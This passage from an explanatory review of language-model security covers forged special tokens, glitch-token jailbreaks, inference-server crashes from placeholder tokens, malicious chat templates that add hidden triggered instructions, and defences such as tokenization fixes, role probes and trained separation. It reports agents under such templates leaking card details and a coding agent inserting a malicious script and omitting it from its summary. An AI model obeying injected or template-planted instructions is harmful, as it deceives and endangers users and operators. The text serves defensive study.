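That figure depends on the same scoring error. The trigger with the longest vector in block 29 had received a score of zero, but when the answers are read correctly, Mamba's accuracy under it was 59.7 percent, almost the same as without a trigger. For the prompts with the reminder, the recalculated correlation is about −0.1 with the corrected score and −0.94 if that trigger is left out. Block 29 may still matter for the other triggers. When the researchers searched for text that lengthened the block's output vector, they found a nonsensical trigger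 that reduced the skill score to 0.117, lower than under most of the plain triggers. They acknowledge that this search may also have changed other things inside the model.

In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026), from the same group, present a detector that runs a document through a copy of Mamba before the main model reads it. For each token, the detector collects up to 409 numbers describing the outputs of 26 blocks rather than one, and a classifier made of decision trees predicts whether the token belongs to a trigger. They trained and tested it on 2,483 résumés, where applicants have an obvious motive to manipulate the reader. Each résumé appeared in three versions: clean, with one or two of 15 triggers, and with harmless sentences of similar form in the same places.

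CLASP reached F1 scores of 95.9 percent for single tokens and 99.3 percent for whole documents. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The document score was 96.9 percent when one trigger at a time was left out of training. It averaged 91.6 percent when a whole family of triggers was left out, and fell to 82.2 percent for the family that mixes special tokens with claims that content has been deleted. The detector processes 1,032 tokens per second and needs less than 4 gigabytes of graphics memory.

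A third of the test documents contained an attack, so the results understate how much false alarms would matter in practice. The published figures imply that CLASP flagged about 0.4 percent of harmless résumés when the triggers were known and about 9 percent in the hardest case. If one résumé in a thousand contained an attack, even the lower rate would produce about four false alarms for every real attack. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore recommend human review. They also note that the errors often involve semicolons or the word "I", which could disadvantage applicants with certain writing styles.

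It is also unclear what the detector recognizes. The sentences labeled harmless include the false answer that the text was safe and kept, which lowered Mamba's accuracy by 5.4 points. Those labeled as triggers include the one with the corrected score, which did no significant harm. The classifier therefore learned labels based partly on a sentence's wording rather than the damage it does. The researchers tested only résumés and did not try an adaptive attacker, who might search for text that clears the memory without producing the usual pattern.

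### Tokens the model hardly knows

In any architecture, a model can misread a token it never properly learned. Training adjusts a token's input vector mainly when the token appears in the text, so the vector of a token that is rare in the training data may stay close to its arbitrary starting values. The model then receives a vector that has little to do with the characters the user sees. *GlitchMiner* (2024) attributes most of these "glitch tokens" to such rarity or to inconsistencies in tokenization, and lists unusually short or oddly positioned vectors among their typical features.

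Users of the forum LessWrong were the first to explore how certain tokens made GPT-2 and GPT-J give bizarre or unrelated answers, according to *GlitchProber* (2024). In 2024, researchers began to search for such tokens automatically. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), by Sander Land and Max Bartolo, looked for under-trained tokens and checked whether models could repeat them. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that glitch tokens' input vectors cluster together, which narrows the search. Glitch tokens made up more than 2 percent of the tokens in three real datasets. The published version of *GlitchMiner* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's gradients to look for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next.

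The problem persists in current models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models. Each model had to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. For six of the models, the table shows the percentage of tokens on which the model failed at least one task and the percentage it failed to repeat.

| Model | Failed any task | Failed repetition |
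|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 13.2 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.8 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.4 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.4 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.2 | 9.1 |

Not all of these tokens are under-trained. Language models often miscount letters in words they know well, and between 15 and 29 percent of the failing tokens failed only the counting task. The two Llama models share a vocabulary, as do the two Gemma models, but in each pair the smaller model failed on more tokens, so part of the failure must come from the model's general ability. Repetition is the better test, although some tokens fail it simply because they contain only part of a character's bytes. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies the weaknesses of such fragments.

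The errors can look like ordinary gaps in a model's knowledge. One model recognized the name of an icon library written as two words, but described a fort-building game when the name was written as one word, which made it a glitch token. Tang and colleagues tested five models on 2,000 glitch tokens each, asking them to state facts about the string, copy it exactly, or complete a code identifier that contained it. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7 percent of the tokens.

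The damage from a glitch token seems to stay mostly with that token. *GlitchPatch* replaces a glitch token's id with the ids of better-known subwords that spell the same text. This raised average accuracy on the three tasks from 45.2 to 67.8 percent but changed accuracy on questions about neighboring words by no more than 0.2 points, so the glitch tokens can't have been disturbing those words much. Unlike a poisoning trigger, then, an under-trained token disrupts how the model reads one string and leaves its reading of the rest of the text largely intact.

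### Glitch tokens and refusals

Glitch tokens can also weaken a model's safety training. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests per model and got unsafe replies in 23.4 percent of cases, compared with 6.1 percent after the repair. The wording of each request stayed the same, so the difference comes from the token ids, much as in the experiments on forged markers with two encodings.

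An earlier paper from largely the same group, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), reports a far higher average unsafe rate of 96.36 percent. Editing the input vectors of the affected tokens reduced it to 2.87 percent. The gap between 96 and 23 percent suggests that success depends heavily on the models and on how the attacker uses the tokens. The paper also reports that the attacks transfer between model families with different tokenizers, and to commercial models and moderation systems. The group disclosed its findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

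This transfer is hard to explain by under-training alone, because a string that is a single under-trained token in one model may be split into several well-trained tokens in another. Some of the effect probably comes from the strangeness of the text, as with other jailbreaks that surround a request with gibberish.

Removing a glitch token from the tokenizer can break longer words that are built from it. When Tang and colleagues deleted the rules that produce these tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, they repaired 40.7 percent of them but broke so many normal tokens that the overall failure rate rose from 11.9 to 12.7 percent. *GlitchPatch* instead leaves the tokenizer unchanged and replaces only the ids of known glitch tokens in its output. For each glitch token, they search in advance for the sequence of subwords that the model handles best. This repaired 85.1 percent of glitch tokens on average and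 left normal tokens unchanged. However, about 5 percent of Qwen's glitch tokens have no alternative spelling in the vocabulary, and the list of replacements has to be rebuilt whenever the model's weights change.

Evidence about individual closed models is more anecdotal, and not every odd reply involves a glitch token. *GlitchPatch* cites a forum post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, as an example from Claude Opus 5. The post describes a short phrase that refers to text below it when there is none. Claude writes the missing text itself and, when asked about it, attributes it to the user. The words in the phrase are common, so poorly trained vectors are an unlikely cause. The post's explanation is that Claude behaves like a base model and completes what it takes to be an unfinished prompt, which would mean that it reads every token correctly but misidentifies whose turn it is.

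## How can special tokens and chat templates compromise the software that runs a model?

An open model is mostly a file of numbers and needs a separate program, called an inference server, to run it. Widely used servers include vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and Ollama. The server applies the chat template, tokenizes the text, matches each image or video placeholder to an attached file, schedules the request alongside other users' requests, and then runs the model. A special token can crash the server before the model runs, and a malicious template can change what the model receives.

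### A placeholder without a video

Pengyu Ding and Ziteng Xu, who work on security at the Chinese company Ant Group, demonstrated such crashes at Black Hat Europe in 2025. Ding and colleagues crashed vLLM with one short text message while it was running Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also accepts images and video.

vLLM has to give every token a position. A word needs only its place in the sequence, but a piece of a video also has a time, a height and a width. The server therefore keeps a list with three numbers for each attached video, which describe its size in these dimensions. To decide how many entries to read, it counts the video placeholders among the token ids.

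Suppose a user types one video placeholder as text and attaches no video. The tokenizer converts the characters into the reserved id, so the server counts one video and tries to read the first entry in the list, which is empty. This raises an error that the program doesn't handle. The code assumed, without checking, that the count would match the list, as it does in ordinary use, when the template adds one placeholder for each file.

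A simple check can catch image tokens that have no matching image. Hugging Face's software for Gemma 3 compares the number of image tokens with the number of attached images. The forum post *Can't perform image inference with Gemma 3 12b it qat4.0* describes the opposite mismatch, in which a user attached an image without a valid placeholder. The software rejected the request with an error that gave both counts.

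### Why one request can affect everyone

One running copy of a server can handle hundreds of users. In vLLM, the error occurs in the worker, the process that runs the model for all of them, rather than in the part that receives each request. According to GitHub's advisory on this fault, *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* (2026), the sender gets a server error, and in some deployments the worker also exits. Capacity then stays reduced until someone restarts it. GitHub (2025) reports in its advisory on an earlier vLLM bug that when workers crash, other users' later requests fail too.

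Two other servers failed in different ways.

| Server | Model | Requests needed | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Qwen2.5-VL | One | The server reads from an empty list, and the worker can exit |
| TensorRT-LLM | Qwen2.5-VL | Two | The first request corrupts the server's internal state, and the second crashes the worker on the graphics processor (GPU) |
| Ollama | Gemma 3 | One | The server accesses memory outside the permitted range and crashes |

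The Ollama failure may be the most serious kind, because attackers can sometimes use memory errors to run their own code. Ding and colleagues mention the possibility of further exploitation but do not demonstrate it.

Separately written programs probably share this weakness because images need special handling in each model family. Ollama explains that passing image vectors from a vision model to a text model can require model-specific logic. Developers can therefore forget the check each time they add support for a new model.

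Ding, Xu and colleagues also report effects on hosted platforms, including Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, NVIDIA's NIM and Meta AI. Some of the open-source servers they tested crashed completely, while others failed only for the user who sent the message.

They then looked for a more serious problem than a crash, a way to read or manipulate other users' conversations. They built a fuzzer, a program that sends many unusual inputs and watches for faults, but it didn't find one. The fuzzer tested the servers only from outside, so the result makes easy leaks less likely but doesn't rule out subtler ones. Requests can also interfere with each other for other reasons. Cybersecurity Help's *Race condition in TensorRT-LLM* (2026) describes a flaw that lets a user tamper with data by sending requests at the same time, but it doesn't mention special tokens.

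### What the vendors fixed

Ding and colleagues reported the faults in July and August 2025. Their slides list vLLM, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft as having fixed them. SGLang, Ollama, Hugging Face's server and TensorRT-LLM had not responded, which is odd in TensorRT-LLM's case because NVIDIA develops it. The developers of MLX, Apple's framework, replied that the fault was not a vulnerability. Meta classed it as "Self-Dos", which suggests it thought attackers could disrupt only their own service.

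The vLLM entry was too optimistic, or at least premature. GitHub's May 2026 advisory, which credits Ding and Xu, lists 0.20.0 as the first fixed version. *vLLM* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, lists versions from 0.6.1 to the 0.19 series as affected. Either an earlier fix was incomplete or this range includes versions that were already safe.

The advisory is also inconsistent about how serious the fault is. Its text describes the severity as high and states that an attacker needs no account, but its score of 6.5 out of 10 is in the medium range and is calculated for an attacker who has basic access. Without that access requirement, the same formula gives 7.5, which counts as high. Both scores are based on a complete loss of service but no loss of confidential data.

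NVIDIA (2026) disclosed in July that users could cause an outage in TensorRT-LLM by making an assertion fail. An assertion is a check that stops a program when something that should be impossible seems to have happened. The crash that Ding and colleagues found also involved a failed assertion, but NVIDIA doesn't mention special tokens in its record, so this may be a different fault. SGLang, Ollama and Hugging Face's server seem to have no public advisory on the placeholder fault.

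vLLM has had related problems that need no placeholder. A request can include settings for the chat template, and GitHub's *vLLM vulnerable to DoS via large Chat Completion or Tokenization requests* (2025) reports that the server used these before validating them properly, which allowed another outage.

A vLLM crash disclosed in July 2026 didn't require unusual text. vLLM can speed up generation by having a small model draft tokens for the large model to check. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54234* (2026), certain combinations of valid requests made this process produce a token id just past the end of the vocabulary. The server changed this id to −1 and fed it back as input. No token has that id, so the GPU hit an error that crashed the engine.

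### When the template itself is malicious

Attackers can also compromise the server through the chat template, which it runs on every request. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops. Anyone who publishes a copy of a model can rewrite its template without changing the weights.

The older danger is that a malicious template can run commands on the computer that loads it. This was possible in 2024 in llama-cpp-python, a tool for running models, because it executed templates without isolating them from the rest of the system. *The Program You Never Read* (Elliott, 2026) describes a similar flaw from 2026 in SGLang, where a single unauthenticated request could take over the server once someone had loaded a malicious model. The two flaws have severity scores of 9.7 and 9.8. The standard remedy is to run templates in a sandbox that blocks dangerous operations,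 but Jinja2's sandbox had two escape routes, which its developers later closed.

A template can also do harm inside a perfect sandbox, because it produces the text the model receives. It can add an instruction, drop the operator's system message or, in Elliott's example, change "do not" to "please" in the user's message, and none of these changes appear in the chat window.

### Testing a hidden instruction

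Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, built templates that add an instruction only when the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase. Let *T*(*m*) be the text that the original template produces for a conversation *m*. The modified template *T*′ then produces

*T*′(*m*) = *p* ⊕ *T*(*m*) if the phrase is present

*T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*) otherwise

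Here *p* is the hidden instruction, which is system text placed before the operator's own. As the second line shows, the model receives exactly the same input as before when the phrase is absent, so ordinary testing will not expose the change, however many tests are run.

The researchers tried this on 18 open models from seven families. The hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 90 to 15 percent when the phrase was present. Neither the phrase alone nor the modified template alone changed accuracy by more than about 2 points on average. The errors were easy to miss. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

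A second instruction made models include a web address chosen by the attacker in 90 percent of cases when the address was visible, 81 percent when it was in a hidden comment and 67 percent when it was encoded. The models never included the address without the instruction. Results on three of the models differed little across four inference servers, as expected, because each server passes the same altered text to the model.

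These figures mostly measure how well models follow system instructions. Fogel and colleagues found that models better at following instructions were also more vulnerable, though they did not establish that one causes the other.

The effect on agents varied more. In AgentDojo, the hidden instruction succeeded in 69 percent of cases on gpt-oss-20b, 61 percent on an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model and 19 percent on Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger phrase, the rate was at most 0.8 percent. Qwen3-8B's rate was low because the model often reasoned only about the user's task or ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning, not because it was cautious. In the successful cases, its reasoning explicitly prioritized the hidden instruction.

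Two smaller demonstrations used real agent software. A shopping agent sent the user's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials and then completed the purchase normally. A coding agent added a malicious script to a web application after the developer made a common request about preparing the application for release, and it did not mention the script in its summary of the changes. An attacker can choose a phrase that the intended victims are likely to write anyway, so the attack needs no further contact with them.

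Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler version in *BadTemplate*. Their template always adds an instruction to the system message, such as to give a certain label to any sentence that contains a trigger word, and leaves the model to detect the trigger. The attack reached success rates of up to 100 percent on text classification in tests on six open and three closed models. The closed models are less relevant to this threat because their providers supply the templates. The added instruction is easier to find because it is always visible to anyone who prints the model's full input.

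In both studies, Hugging Face's automatic scans did not flag the modified files. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to check templates, but it detected only a small fraction of the malicious ones. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither committed to a fix.

### Malicious templates on Hugging Face

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and, in November 2026, found five with malicious templates. All five were in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, the tokenizer and the template into one file. The publishers advertised all five as uncensored or altered to refuse less.

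One account had published two of the models, with a Windows trojan appended to each file after the weights. Programs that load GGUF files never read that part, so the models worked normally. The template contained an instruction for the model to begin every reply with a command that, if the user ran it, would extract the trojan from the file and start it. The trojan could steal browser passwords and record keystrokes.

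This attacker uploaded the files with clean templates on November 22 and 24, then replaced the templates on November 26, the day of the scan. Copies downloaded before the replacement therefore contain the trojan but not the text that prompts the user to start it.

A second account had published the other three models. When the user's latest message contained two very common words, the template inserted a false system instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. This follows the pattern that Fogel and colleagues had tested. The outcome is unknown because it depends on whether the model follows the instruction and on the agent's permissions, and Düzgün couldn't obtain the script to see what it did.

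The number of victims is also unknown, despite the title of Düzgün's report. Hugging Face counted 2,428 downloads, but one person can download a file several times or never run it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of those downloads to the two models with the trojan and 482 to the other three.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German follow-up, independently supports part of the report. It found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. It also found a model on Ollama's site, with 173 downloads, whose file had the same digital fingerprint as one of the malicious files. However, the overall count appears to come only from Düzgün's scan.

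Most of the 3.27 million repositories don't contain GGUF files. Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 that did in April 2026, so the five repositories would make up roughly one in 36,000 of those. The true share is probably higher, because a scan finds only the patterns it looks for, and Fogel and colleagues note that an attacker can disguise the trigger or scatter the logic across the template. The late change to the first account's templates also shows that a file can become dangerous after it has passed a scan.

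### Software faults and misplaced trust

The crashes and forged turns both happen because control and data are mixed. In the crashes, an untrusted user's text supplies the number of videos in the request, which only the server should determine. Neutralizing typed markers in the tokenizer would remove the reserved id in both cases.

Placeholder crashes and templates that run commands on the host belong with ordinary software vulnerabilities, even though the crashes begin with a special token. A programmer can fix the crashes by making vLLM compare two counts, confirm that the check covers every case and release a new version the same week. Forged turns need a different repair, because nobody can add such a check to a model's learned sense of who is speaking. The vLLM check protects only the server, so a forged turn will still reach the model if the tokenizer converts typed markers into special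 tokens.

Templates with hidden instructions fit neither group well. The server renders the template correctly, and the model obeys text that really is in the system message. A model that identified every speaker perfectly would still be vulnerable, because the attacker doesn't need to forge a role. Fogel and colleagues point out that servers fully patched against template code execution remain exposed. The mistake happens earlier, when someone installs a stranger's template without realizing that it is a program and can do more than format text.

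## Which defences work, and against which attacks?

A forged turn passes through the tokenizer, the model and the program that carries out tool calls before it does harm, and a defender can intervene at each point. The tokenizer is the easiest place to start because a change there requires no retraining.

### Encoding markers as ordinary text

The usual advice is to turn on the Hugging Face tokenizer option that encodes special tokens as subwords. Removing the reserved ids lowers the success rate of forged turns by 39 to 66 points on three of four model families. But the option covers only tokens with the "special" flag, and developers often leave that flag off the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning.

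Zhan and colleagues tested the option on the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face whose tokenizers load without custom code. Many of these models share a tokenizer, so there were 67 distinct configurations. They encoded every added token with and without the option, and counted a token as exposed only if an attacker could produce its id by typing inside a message. In 33 configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option leaves 1 to 19 tool-protocol tokens exposed, counting reasoning markers. Qwen3 has 6 such tokens and DeepSeek-V3.1 has 13, while Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss have none.

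Yang and colleagues found a similar result in a separate audit of 256 tokenizers. By default, typed text could produce a control token's id in all of them. With the option on, it still could in 56.6 percent. That share was 84.7 percent for Qwen's tokenizers and zero for those of Meta, Google and OpenAI.

Zhan and colleagues then used only the exposed tokens to build an attack that closes the real tool result and opens a false second one. Compared with splitting the same markers into subwords, keeping the reserved ids raised the attack's success by 9.4 points on Seed-OSS-36B, 11.7 on Qwen3-8B, 15.7 on GLM-4.5 and 19.9 on Qwen3-32B. The option therefore leaves a weakness in the channel that carries untrusted text, though a less serious one than it closes. The false tool result succeeded 18 to 51 points less often than a forged system turn, probably because a second tool result has no more authority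 than the first.

A complete fix has to cover every control token, whatever its flag. If *E*(*t*) is the set of ids that the tokenizer produces for an untrusted text *t*, and *C* is the set of control ids, the requirement is

*E*(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅ for every *t*

Both groups meet this requirement by encoding trusted and untrusted text separately. Yang and colleagues call their version nameless tokenization. The software first renders the chat template with a placeholder for each message and writes the template's markers directly as ids. It then encodes everything else with a copy of the tokenizer that has no table of added tokens, so no typed string can produce a control id. In a test with 16,415 altered marker strings, 27.3 percent still produced a control id under ordinary tokenization, 5.1 percent did with the option on, and none did under nameless tokenization.

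Developers can easily make the mistake of calling the subword algorithm directly. This also avoids the added tokens, but it skips the steps that prepare the text, so it drops leading spaces and returns nothing for an emoji. Zhan and colleagues point out that it appears to work on the plain marker strings a developer would use to test it.

Separate encoding interferes very little with normal use. It changed no tokens in 545 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo. Agents completed 69.0 percent of their tasks with it and 64.9 percent without it, a difference within the noise, although the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. In practice, separate encoding mainly requires software that knows which parts of the prompt are untrusted.

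### Deleting or disguising markers

Many applications filter marker strings out of untrusted text instead. Yang and colleagues compared three such filters with nameless tokenization on five open models. The table gives average attack success rates in percent. The last column shows how often the models correctly copied, counted or edited markers in a harmless document.

| Treatment of typed markers | Forged user turn | Forged tool result | Misspelled markers | Harmless tasks about markers |
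|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 33.1 | 93.0 | 8.5 |
| Delete them | 74.6 | 34.0 | 93.0 | 2.2 |
| Replace them with a placeholder | 77.8 | 64.4 | 93.0 | 23.0 |
| Replace their characters with look-alikes | 94.7 | 23.8 | 93.0 | 24.1 |
| Nameless tokenization | 92.8 | 7.4 | 93.0 | 59.9 |

Yang and colleagues recommend nameless tokenization because it preserves the text. In their results, however, deletion stops more forged user turns, presumably because it removes the marker's text as well as its token ID. On Ministral-3-8B, when the system message also told the model to treat the user's text as data, forged turns succeeded in 0.7 percent of cases with deletion and 23.3 percent with nameless tokenization. An operator whose users never discuss chat templates may reasonably prefer deletion.

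This advantage is easily lost, because a filter catches only the strings on its list. None of the treatments affected misspelled markers. The placeholder nearly doubled the success of forged tool results, so a filter can also make an attack more effective.

Some applications rely on the templating engine that assembles the prompt for escaping. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines Handlebars, which by default escapes the characters that have a special meaning in HTML. This can affect only markers that contain those characters. Some model families write their markers in square brackets, which HTML escaping leaves unchanged, so developers may be wrong to assume that it protects a prompt as well as it protects a web page.

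### Searching for substitute markers

An attacker who knows that the server removes reserved ids can look for other text with the same effect. Zhan and colleagues simulated this with 115 to 133 alternatives to the marker for each model, ranging from small changes in its spelling to ordinary words with nearby input vectors. They tried every candidate on one set of cases and then ran the best one on a separate set. The table gives the success rate of the attacker's best option for direct harm, in percent, and the protection that remained after the search, in percentage points.

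| Model | No defense | Defense, six fixed respellings | Defense, full search | Remaining protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 | 74.9 | 81.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0 | 52.8 | 92.2 | 5.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0 | 26.3 | 70.4 | 1.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 33.0 | 72.6 | 12.2 |

The defence looks strong against the fixed respellings on three of the models. After the search for substitutes, the attack came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of its success rate without the defence. The best substitute on the same three models was an ordinary token close to the marker in vector space. A tokenizer can't block such tokens, because harmless messages contain them too.

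The attacker needs the model's input vectors to find nearby tokens, and these vectors are public for open models. The search only has to be run once, because the chosen spellings worked about as well on new cases as on the ones used to select them. On most of these models, correct tokenization therefore weakens but does not stop an attack with copied markers, and an attacker who has studied the model can restore most of the attack's lost success.

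### Training models to rank and separate their inputs

The instruction hierarchy relies on the template's role markers to separate sources. It helps against a plain instruction in an email but not against a forged turn. Most of the recent closed models tested in AgentDojo obeyed forged turns almost as readily as they obeyed the real user.

StruQ (2024) uses reserved separators to put instructions and data in separate channels, and trains the model to obey only the instruction channel. It also deletes those separators wherever they appear in the data. SecAlign (2025) trains the model on pairs of replies to prefer the reply that performs the user's task over the one that follows an injected instruction. Meta SecAlign applies this approach to larger models and gives untrusted data its own message role.

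The filter makes StruQ's protection hard to interpret. A forged separator may fail because the filter deleted it or because the model learned to ignore it, and only the learned behaviour would help against a substitute that the filter misses. Zhan and colleagues suggest testing all three methods with their comparison of identical text under different ids, but they did not run this test. It could show whether the training removes the authority of the reserved marker or only the model's response to surface cues.

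The most direct defence is to train the model on forged markers. On Qwen3.5-27B, this training also helped against unfamiliar marker formats, but not against misleading content. Zhu and colleagues expect attackers to respond by changing the patterns, and warn that such training may reduce a model's general performance.

Adding defensive instructions to the prompt takes less effort than training the model, but protects it less. Spotlighting marks untrusted passages and tells the model to treat them as data. Phantom, the automated template search, succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 76.0 percent of AgentDojo's office cases without a defense and in 76.6 percent with spotlighting. A filter for markup tags lowered the rate only to 74.0 percent. A separate model trained to recognize injections lowered it to 18.2 percent, but also interfered with the agent's legitimate work. Under a plain-language injection,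 the agent completed the user's own task in 76 percent of runs without this detector and 25 percent with it.

### Giving each source its own vectors

In an ordinary model, a word has the same input vector whether it comes from the user or from a web page. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a proof that such models can't prevent every injection unless something enforces a separation between control and data. It argues that shared vectors keep the model from reliably recovering where text came from, that attention lets untrusted text into the computations that determine what the model does, and that finite training can't cover the unlimited number of ways to express the same instruction.

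The first part holds only if the markers don't already provide the missing information. The two-layer transformer that Edelman and colleagues built by hand recovers this information from the real markers, provided that these can't occur inside a message, which correct tokenization ensures. The other two parts are harder to avoid, because a text may still influence a model's decision even when the model has identified its source. The proof also concerns perfect prevention, and an imperfect defence can still make attacks rare.

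One architectural remedy is to add the source to every token. With segment embeddings, the model receives

*x*ᵢ = *E*(*t*ᵢ) + *S*(*r*ᵢ)

where *E*(*t*ᵢ) is the usual vector for the token at position *i*, and *S*(*r*ᵢ) is a second learned vector for its source *r*ᵢ. ASIDE instead rotates the vectors of all data tokens by 90 degrees, so the same word enters the model differently as an instruction and as data. In both designs the server assigns the source, and an attacker can't change it by typing.

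Edelman and colleagues note that the original papers on role embeddings, position gaps and multi-stream models report better resistance to injections but don't test forged special tokens. Yang and colleagues have tested segment embeddings and ASIDE against such tokens. They used three versions of one model that ASIDE's developers released, which differ only in how they separate instructions from data. The table gives accuracy and attack success in percent, with ordinary tokenization.

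| Measure | No separation | Segment embeddings | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 86.1 | 85.1 | 74.7 |
| Success of a plain instruction | 7.4 | 15.5 | 0.0 |
| Success of misspelled markers | 74.0 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Success of a forged user turn | 61.1 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| Success of a forged system turn | 98.0 | 20.6 | 0.0 |

ASIDE stopped nearly all the attacks, but it lowered accuracy by 11.4 points, which is a lot for a general-purpose assistant. Segment embeddings lowered accuracy by only one point, but about a quarter of forged user turns still succeeded. Adding nameless tokenization to segment embeddings reduced the success rate of forged user turns to 2.0 percent but raised that of forged system turns from 20.6 to 63.2 percent. Developers therefore can't assume that two defences together protect better than either does alone.

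These results come from one base model and a fixed set of attacks. The attacker did not search for text that works despite the rotation. That kind of search exposed the limits of the tokenizer defence.

Multi-stream models, proposed in 2026, put each role's tokens in a separate stream, so a forged marker in the tool stream would have no shared sequence to interrupt. Yang and colleagues did not test such a model, and there seems to be no published test of one against forged markers.

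### Comparing the perceived role with the true one

Role spoofing has an unusual weakness because the server assembles the conversation and so always has a record of which text came from a tool. If the server could also measure which role the model assigns to each piece of text, any mismatch would reveal the attack.

Edelman and colleagues first tried to detect injections by questioning the model. A user quoted a passage from the conversation and asked, "Did I send this to you?" In 1,000 conversations per condition, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B misattributed part of every injected tool output and none of the clean ones. When the researchers added a sentence to the injection telling the model to attribute every message to a tool, questioning exposed none of the injections on Gemma and 25 percent on Qwen. Questioning also takes much more computation, because the server would have to ask about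 every passage.

Linear probes avoid both problems. They read the model's activations while it processes the conversation, so they need no additional reply and don't depend on what the model is willing to answer. For each token *i* in a tool output, the probe produces a score *q*ᵢ, which is high when the token looks to the model like something other than tool output. The score of a message *m* is that of its most suspicious token:

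score(*m*) = max *q*ᵢ, over all tokens *i* in *m*

Using the maximum instead of the average prevents an attacker from hiding a short forged turn in a long harmless document, because padding lowers the average but not the maximum. With this method, the probes caught every injection in the same test, including those with the added sentence.

To train the probes, the researchers generated conversations with realistic sequences of user, assistant and tool turns but filled the messages with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. They used 86,650 of these documents for each probe, none containing an injection. Probes trained this way did better than those trained on coherent text.

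A likely reason is that random content carries no clue about its source. A probe trained on real conversations can learn that short requests come from users and structured data comes from tools, so it may detect the style of the text instead of the role the model assigns to it. With random content, the probe can rely only on what the model derives from the role markers. Yet these probes also caught injections that relied on user-like wording alone. This suggests that the model represents a perceived user in much the same way whether the cue is a marker or the wording, although Edelman and colleagues did not test this explanation.

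In the main comparison, the probes caught more than 99 percent of the attacks and raised no false alarms in 2,156 clean runs. That result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.14 percent, or one in 700 runs. The probes outperformed both probes trained directly on examples of injections and the best of over 100 versions based on the earlier role probes of Ye and colleagues, which were trained on single messages. The test included only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, which is reasonable for a detector meant to catch successful attacks.

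The probes detect only role spoofing. If a model correctly identifies an email as tool output but follows its instructions anyway, the probe has no role error to flag. The same is true when a malicious chat template adds a hidden instruction to the system message, because the server and the model both treat the text as part of that message. Edelman and colleagues don't report an attack optimized to both fool the model and evade the probe. Such an attack may be possible, since a probe can be accurate without reading the exact signal that drives the model's behavior.

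Recurrent models need a different detector, such as CLASP, which looks for text that overwrites the model's hidden state. CLASP performs well on triggers it was trained on and less well on new ones.

### Injection rates in system cards

Anthropic already uses probes in many of its products, but they flag content that looks like an injected instruction rather than compare roles. In some products, an "auto mode" adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports tests with attackers who refined their injections over many attempts. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded with reasoning switched on. The last two columns show results for Opus 5 with probes in the first two settings and with auto mode in the browser.

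| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5 | 3.70 | 0 | 0 of 129 |

The model improved greatly between versions, and safeguards further reduced the attack success rate in coding and browsing. In the coding tests only 0.18 percent of attempts succeeded, but the attacker eventually broke 10 percent of the scenarios, so the rate per attempt can be misleading. The browser result is the best of the three, though zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2 percent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this result with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection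 may never be fully solved.

OpenAI's own failure rates for GPT-5.6 vary widely with the attacker's position. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the August update of the system card gives Sol, the most capable version, a failure rate of about 0.05 percent when an automated attacker writes as the user and 3.77 percent when the instructions are hidden in content that an agent reads.

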